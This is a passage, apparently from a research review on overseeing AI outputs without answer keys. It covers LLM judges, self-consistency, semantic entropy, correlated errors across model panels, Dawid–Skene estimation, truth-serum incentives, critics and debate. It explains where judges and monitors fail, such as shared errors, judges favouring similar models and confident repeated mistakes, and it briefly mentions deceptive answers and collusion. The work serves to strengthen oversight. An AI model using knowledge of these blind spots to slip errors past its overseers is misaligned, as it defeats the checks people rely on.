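In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both solvers and judges. Judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. Errors by stronger models were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. A judge may therefore become inadequate when the answering model improves. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly reports that newer judges looking for illegitimate shortcuts to right answers missed them on problems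 beyond their own ability.

### What the strongest judges can recover

Recent models can answer many of the questions that defeated earlier judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct response from two. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability without writing any reasoning, scored 66.6% without a reference answer and 88.0% with one written by GPT-5.6. Eleven of the 14 models of this type scored between 90% and 93% with such a reference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% without a reference when it reasoned at length. Reasoning first raised GPT-5.6's score without a reference from 84.4% to 93.1%.

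Opus 5.5 had no such success with the solar-cell questions, where it rejected many correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* attributes these rejections to the model's inability to verify statistics about a whole literature. A judge can solve a logic puzzle using only the question, but it needs the measurements to calculate their median.

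In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in one setting, where judges checked individual values in an agent's calls to software tools. When the researchers moved the source of the correct value beyond the end of the judge's input and left a wrong value visible, AUROC fell from at least 0.92 to below 0.50 for all four judges. It rose back to at least 0.98 for the three judges that were given the full history.

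In other cases the judge could see the correct value, which was a default written in the tool's description. Seven judges still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values stated in the dialogue. The language-model judges ran with reasoning turned off, so these results may overstate the problem for judges that reason before deciding.

### Letting a model write the reference

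A judge can partly make up the loss by solving the task first and using its own answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between solving and judging ability by 0.35 on average, which makes it easier to choose a judge from its test scores. But the judge's mistakes in solving the task also carry over into its verdicts. In Krumdick and colleagues' test with two responses, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't.

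Judges often try to solve the problem themselves without being told to. Zhou and colleagues looked at cases where judges had rejected correct solutions to hard problems. In 39% of these cases, the judge had made a mistake in its own attempt.

A different model can write the reference instead. Ma and colleagues gave a separate model the full history but hid the proposed value so the model couldn't repeat it. In the test with the hidden source, its notes raised the AUROC of all four judges to at least 0.98. Hiding the value mattered, since three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values when the researchers instead selected passages that contained the proposed value.

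A shared reference can also save money. Subramanian used one answer from GPT-5.6 to help a cheaper model judge 16 responses, for about half a cent per question. Using GPT-5.6 to reason about the responses directly cost about 8 cents and was not more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

An error in a reference answer can make a judge misgrade every response to that question. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned. People can improve the judges' grading by checking model-written references, without writing every answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human-written ones.

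### When the reference contradicts the judge's knowledge

A judge may also ignore a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark responses against the reference provided, so a response that matched the wrong reference should have passed. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The model often rejected responses that matched the reference exactly.

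The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judges already believed, which suggests they understood the instructions. Larger models weren't consistently better, but reasoning seemed to help. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons first fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points.

Other judges follow a wrong reference too readily. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) measured marking errors as a fraction of the available marks. An official solution reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average error from 0.120 to 0.065, but a false solution raised it to 0.249. GPT-5.2's error fell from 0.131 to 0.083 with the official solution and rose to 0.381 with the false one. A worked solution may be more persuasive than a bare answer that the judge recognises as wrong.

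A judge should follow its reference when an examiner wants responses marked against a fixed key, but an overseer who wants to know what is true would prefer a judge that detects a mistake in the key, as some of Krumdick and colleagues' judges did.

### When checking is easier than solving

The hidden-solver argument doesn't apply when a judge can check an answer without solving the problem. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Finding those factors by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. The judge needs neither a reference nor the ability to factorise, and a program can do the multiplication more reliably than a language model.

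Zhou and colleagues give another example from optimisation. For certain minimisation problems, a model can supply both a proposed solution and a certificate proving that no solution can have a value below a given amount. If the proposed solution has exactly that value, it is optimal, and the judge doesn't have to search for alternatives. Chen and colleagues likewise exclude from their model any task with an easy local check, such as whether the units of a physical quantity are right.

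It is less clear how far this advantage extends to hard questions in general. *UQ* (2025) tested models on 500 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. As models became more capable, their accuracy rose faster at validating answers than at producing them. Zhou and colleagues saw little improvement on their hardest problems, but they tested mostly small open models, none stronger than GPT-4o or Qwen's larger models of the time.

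One output can contain both kinds of claim. Suppose a model outputs a delivery route, its length of 900 kilometres, and the claim that no shorter route exists. A judge can confirm the length by adding up the distances, but the sum doesn't show that the route is the shortest. Without a certificate, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to check that.

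## What does it show when a model keeps giving the same answer?

An overseer with no certificate and no judge that can solve the problem can still ask the model the same question again. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its answers can differ between attempts. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Researchers call agreement among repeated answers self-consistency. Many developers treat high agreement as a sign that an answer is right, and some use it as a reward in training.

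### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest method is a majority vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first 20 miles from the start and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B answered once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was higher on problems where more samples agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested using agreement to estimate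 how uncertain a model is.

A vote needs short answers that a program can match. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, adapted the idea to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, and then 20 more passages about each person at a higher temperature. In one version of their method, a language model reads each sentence of the original passage and decides whether each of the 20 samples supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The suspicion score of sentence *i* is the average over the *N* samples:

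S(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *x*ᵢₙ,

where *x*ᵢₙ is the value for sample *n*. If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence and 15 don't, its score is 0.75. Manakul and colleagues expected a model to describe Lionel Messi as a footballer almost every time, but to be unsure of the profession of a "John Smith". Annotators found errors in 73% of GPT-3's sentences. SelfCheckGPT picked out the false sentences more accurately than scores based on GPT-3's own word probabilities.

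Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how widely answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this decision, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together.
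3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, and performs about equally well. Suppose ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings. Their entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong.

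Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The step that groups answers by meaning sometimes fails. It separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" as the launch date of a television service, for example, so the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. Results also vary between models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found an AUROC of 0.638 for self-consistency. Semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what is expected.

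Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for *confabulations*, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model may sometimes name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and other times KRAS G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

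### When wrong answers repeat

All three methods assume that wrong answers vary while the right answer repeats. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If it gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the right answer. If it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will usually pick that one, and more samples make this more likely.

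Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, and *n*ₐ of them are the answer *a*, the probability that two of the wrong answers match is

C = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

With four wrong answers, three of them identical, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, so Althoubi could compare the two modes within each model. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern held when Althoubi included only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode.

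Voting remained useful because reasoning also reduced the number of errors. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. But anyone who sees only the level of agreement can't tell the errors that survive a vote from correct answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied errors that models made with high confidence, meaning an average probability of at least 95% for each piece of a word. One such error was naming Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which John le Carré wrote. They took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's persisted. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced these figures to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the correct answer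 still appeared only 12.4% and 10.8% of the time, so when the models changed an answer, they usually gave another wrong one.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether self-consistency could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers for each model. Its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, close to chance. This does not contradict the average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, because the test left out uncertain answers, where measuring agreement helps most. The exact values also need replication, because the researchers report a perfect area under the precision-recall curve for Qwen, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.516 on the same answers.

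The problem may come partly from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 22,267 factual questions, Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors before this training and 1,366 after it. The number of confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35 in the five model families that Huang and colleagues tested. They argue that training on preferred answers keeps raising a model's confidence even where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

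### Do larger models repeat their errors too?

Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B are small, but larger models also repeat errors. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, 77% of GPT-4.1's answers had at least 80% agreement, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

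The table compares this result with two others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured agreement among eight samples on financial questions, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question from GPT-5 on the US law school admission test.

| Model and questions | Level of agreement | Answers reaching it | Wrong among those | Wrong among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, science | At least 80% of 50 | 77% | 48% | 52% |
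| GPT-4.1-mini with reasoning, science | At least 80% of 50 | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 8 of 8 | 82% | About 23% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 8 of 8 | 36% | About 14% | 40% |
| GPT-5, law school admission | 5 of 5 | 93% | At most about 1% | 3% |

*For the finance and law school rows, the fourth column follows from the published shares. The last column counts majority answers for GPT-4.1 and single answers for the others.*

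High agreement gave an overseer almost no information about whether GPT-4.1 was right, since it lowered the chance of an error only from 52% to 48%. It was far more informative for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen3-8B but rarely repeated the same error eight times. Unanimous answers from GPT-5 were nearly always right, mainly because the test was easy for GPT-5. On 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 wrong first answers and changed none of the right ones to wrong, leaving ten errors.

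Ding's participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both answered 48% correctly, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1-mini. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. Newer, stronger models may behave differently. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that voting worked as expected for GPT-5.2 but did not improve every model.

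An overseer can't judge how likely a repeated answer is to be right without knowing how often the model repeats its errors on similar questions. The overseer can measure that rate on questions with known answers, but can only guess it for a new kind of problem. Asking several different models instead may help, though they can share errors too.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. Suppose a biography gives the wrong birthplace and then names a school in that town. The second claim fits the first, so the model may show little uncertainty about the school.

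In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects such errors. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Chakrabarti checked their claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many unsupported claims that followed another (10,900) as those that began a run (2,858).

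Chakrabarti argues that the model treats its own false claim as part of the text to continue. Its uncertainty rises when it writes the first false claim but halves within one word piece, while its predictions differ from a stronger model's for longer. In the largest of these models, an unsupported claim was 1.7 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one.

These results compare errors only with other errors, so they do not show how many errors of each kind a given cut-off would catch. But they suggest that an overseer who finds one false claim in a long answer should check the next few carefully, even if the model seems sure of them. Asking about each claim in a new conversation might also help, since that conversation would not contain the earlier mistake.

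### Changing the question

Asking the same question again cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. The overseer can instead change the question in a way that should leave the answer the same or change it predictably. Software testers call a rule that links the two answers a *metamorphic relation*. For the sine function, one such rule is

sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*.

If a program that computes sines returns 0.50 for π/6 and 0.48 for 5π/6, the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x) shows that at least one value is wrong, but not which one.

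Passing a test like this proves much less than failing it. A program that returns twice the correct sine satisfies the rule at every angle. It fails a second rule, sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, because its squared values add up to 4. However, a program that returns −sin *x* satisfies both rules and is wrong at almost every angle. Each extra rule excludes some faulty programs, but a finite list generally leaves others.

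Similar rules apply to language models. Rewording a question should not change the answer, and the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question should not change which option the model picks. When Ding reordered the options in GPQA questions, the majority answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each question has one correct option, so whenever the majority answer changed, at least one of the two answers was wrong. Some of the agreement among the original samples had come from an option's position rather than its content.

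An older experiment shows that giving the same answer twice is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, asked a version of GPT-3 factual questions, then asked them again but had its answer begin with words such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Across two question sets, correct answers stayed the same in 83% to 90% of cases and wrong ones in 33% to 48%.

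On one of these sets, 34.5% of the original answers were correct. With "It must be", 82.8% of the correct answers and 32.9% of the wrong ones stayed the same. Unchanged correct answers therefore made up 28.6% of all answers (0.345 × 0.828) and unchanged wrong answers made up 21.5% (0.655 × 0.329), so only 57% of the unchanged answers were correct. A change was a useful warning, because just 12% of the answers that changed had been correct.

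Violating a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule holds. A reworded question may have a slightly different meaning, and two answers may look different when they are compatible, as with "1998" and "1 October 1998". A model's answers also vary when the question is unchanged, so a careful overseer compares several samples of each version.

Rules for calculations are less ambiguous. In the tutoring example, the official could test the program the agent used for its analysis. Reordering the pupils in the data should not change the mean rating, and adding one point to every rating should raise the mean by exactly one point.

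### Signals from inside the model

The probabilities a model assigns to words can help detect some errors that it repeats. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 96%. The other 4% may belong almost entirely to one alternative or be spread over hundreds, and the entropy of the whole distribution is higher when the 4% is spread out. Huang and colleagues found that this entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen on the confident answers where self-consistency was close to chance.

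They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the numbers in a model's intermediate layers. Probes on the middle layers of three versions of Mistral had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 on a set of 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong. The models' internal states therefore contained some information about correctness that their repeated answers did not.

The gain was modest. When Huang and colleagues rejected the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy, accuracy among the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. To use this method, an overseer needs access to the model's probabilities or internal states, which companies don't always provide.

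Probes also need training on answers already marked right or wrong, which is a disadvantage for new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on models' final internal states. Its average AUROC was 0.687, about 0.10 lower than semantic entropy's, and it did worse on question sets that differed from its training data.

The meaning of a confidence signal can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In Althoubi's experiment, a high probability for Qwen3-8B's final answer predicted that the answer was right when the model answered without reasoning, but wrong when it reasoned first. Althoubi also used confidence signals to weight votes, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

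Combining signals has had mixed results. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, including semantic entropy and stability under rewording, and reports an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on mathematics problems and found no gain on other benchmarks.

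## Can several models stand in for a missing answer key?

An overseer can catch an error that one model makes every time by asking several models the same question and accepting the answer most of them give. This works well only if different models make different mistakes.

### The jury argument

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet explained why a group can be more reliable than its members. His argument assumes that each voter picks the right one of two answers more than half the time, and that the voters err independently. If three such voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. With nine voters the figure is 90%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. When all nine agree, they are wrong in about one in 2,000 such cases.

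Voters who make the same mistakes provide less evidence. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two voters. It is 0 if one voter's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same questions. If the error of a single voter has variance *v*, the average error of *n* voters has variance

*v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

The average of *m* independent voters has variance *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

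*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

This *m* is the effective number of votes. Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.8 votes, and even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

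All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of these unanimous labels (9%) were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason first slightly raised the correlation, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

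Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with a definite answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

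Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about capable models with a measure called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA corrects for chance agreement, here the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Nine judge models, given no reference answers, then marked free-text answers from 39 models. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

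A judge from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check. A judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. This is why judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves in a study by Kim and colleagues.

More recent models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts.

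| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| These six and the five small models, with one prompt each | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

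*Ties count as wrong. They affected 13% of the pairs in the first row and at most 5% in the others.*

The small models had more than twice as many effective votes as GPT, Claude and Grok together, but their majority was far less accurate. The effective number of votes measures how much the judges repeat each other, and an overseer also needs to know how accurate they are. The effective number does matter for significance tests, because counting every vote as a separate observation will often produce a significant difference between two systems where there is none. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was significant only when they ignored the shared errors.

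Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation comes from hard questions, which any model would be likely to get wrong. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found a median CAPA of 0.498 across 27,842 items, but a median correlation of −0.018 after adjusting for each item's difficulty. Kohli could attribute only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, or 14% with a finer measure.

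Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, while Zinner used an item-response model. Such a model normally infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question would look hard if most models shared a misconception about it. In both cases, models that fail together can still give an overseer a large majority for a wrong answer.

### When a mixed panel helps

Mixing models can still improve on asking one model many times. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, divided about 40 samples per question among the members of a team, then took a majority vote and calculated semantic entropy over all the answers. For comparison, they tested each member alone with the same total number of samples. Of 586 teams whose members were strong and similar in ability, 92% answered more accurately than their best member. The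 average gain was 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median one. In 92% of the teams, semantic entropy also separated right answers from wrong ones better for the team than for the best single model.

A panel does less well when one member is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no set of tasks on which a jury of three or four judges was significantly better than the best single judge.

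However, someone has to know the right answers to some questions to identify the best judge. An overseer who doesn't know which model is best may reasonably prefer a panel to a single model chosen at random.

The most accurate models don't necessarily form the best panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that they do if their errors are independent, but correlated errors can make a weaker model more useful than another strong one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges from a pool of 32 and replaced at most two members. The new panels were more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth individually, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Adding judges without regard to their errors achieved little, since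 all 32 counted as only about two votes.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreements

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. It would be better to give accurate judges more weight, and in 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each judge's accuracy without knowing any right answers.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Three judges mark the same claims as true or false. Their errors are independent, and each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims. Let *a*₁ be the accuracy of the first judge and *d*₁ = 2*a*₁ − 1, and likewise for the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of claims on which judges 1 and 2 agree, *A*₁₂, satisfies

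2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂.

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

*d*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the claims, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *d*₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *d*₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

Dawid and Skene's method also handles more judges, more possible answers, and judges who confuse some answers more than others. It can start from the majority answers and estimate each judge's error rates against them. It then uses these rates to weight the votes and work out new answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

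The equation has a second solution, *d*₁ = −0.8. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The overseer has to assume that the judges are generally better than chance.

Shared mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose three judges learned 100 claims from the same textbook, which is wrong about 20 of them. Each judge independently gives the textbook's view 90% of the time. The method will estimate that every judge is 90% accurate, but their real accuracy is 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The pattern of votes would have been the same if the textbook had been right about everything, so no calculation that uses only the votes can distinguish the two situations.

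*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 ten-option questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong according to the answer key. On some of these, every model chose the same option. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. Someone has to check the question itself to find out.

On Kohli's sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. It beat the majority vote by 0.8 percentage points on one of three other data sets and did not beat it on the other two. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy on known answers gained at most 0.2 points, so better estimates of accuracy would not have helped much.

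Results are better for judges that compare texts. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give each text *i* a quality score *s*ᵢ and each judge *k* a noise level σₖ. The probability that judge *k* prefers text *i* to text *j* is then

1 / (1 + exp[−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ]).

The method finds the scores and noise levels that best fit all the comparisons, without any human labels. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its preferences, and such judges tended to receive high noise levels. On standard sets of summaries and other generated texts, the resulting rankings were consistently better than those from simple averages. But if every judge preferred longer texts, the method could rank texts by length instead of quality.

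Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists have designed schemes that reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, participants earn more if their answers help predict what others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied this idea to language models and found that it resisted deceptive answers without a stronger model as judge. The paper's theorems cover one participant who deceives while the others answer honestly, but not collusion, on which the paper offers only initial results.

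Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks for two things: the respondent's own answer, and a prediction of how many respondents will give each answer. If a share *x* of respondents gives an answer and the average prediction was *y* (a geometric mean), everyone who gave that answer receives

ln(*x* / *y*).

Suppose 40% of respondents say that a proof is flawed, although respondents predicted 25% on average. Each respondent who calls it flawed receives ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Each of the 60% who call it sound receives ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, because their answer was less common than predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

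Respondents in this scheme score higher by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the proof is flawed will expect that belief to be more common than other people predict. The argument assumes that all respondents start with the same prior beliefs and update them correctly, and that there are enough respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train a model, points out that whoever runs the scheme doesn't know how many respondents are needed, because the number depends on their prior beliefs.

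Prelec also identified two conditions that weaken the incentive. In one, respondents already know how common each answer is, so they learn little more from their own opinion. In the other, respondents give the same answer for different reasons, which is a realistic concern with models.

Both schemes reward a sincere answer, which may still be false. Three models that learned the same error from their training data can all report it honestly.

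### Critics that point to specific errors

A vote shows only whether a judge accepts an output. A critique can locate the error, which gives the overseer something to check. If the critique is that the numbers in one row of a table add up to 41 and not 43, the overseer can add them up without an answer key.

*FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Liu and Shah that models were poor at noticing flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

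Recent evidence on scientific papers mostly favours critics that look for technical errors. The AI conference AAAI-26 added one review labelled as AI-written to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. That paper's own study of finance papers found that a model can tell whether a paper is correct and clearly written, but not whether it is important.

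King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of their judges was ChatGPT, whose judgments may resemble those of the Claude model that wrote the reviews. Former editors also compared the reviews, but Li notes that they hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors.

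In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. An overseer should therefore check that a passage or figure exists before accepting a complaint about it.

Even a complaint about a real passage can be hard to settle. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used two panels of three judges to evaluate AI reviews. The first panel compared the reviews with a list of errors the researchers had planted, and its judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. The second panel had no list and had to decide whether complaints about unaltered papers were valid. Its judges' verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, although they could see the full papers.

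A critic's failure to find an error is also weaker evidence than a confirmed error, because the critic may have missed one. A single confirmed error may be enough to reject a proof.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge decides between them. Exposing the other's errors helps a debater win, so the judge may reach a correct verdict on a question it couldn't answer alone.

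In the best-known early success, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Model judges were correct 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one, while human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

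In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of tasks. Debate again helped judges who could not see the text. When there was no hidden text, as in mathematics questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

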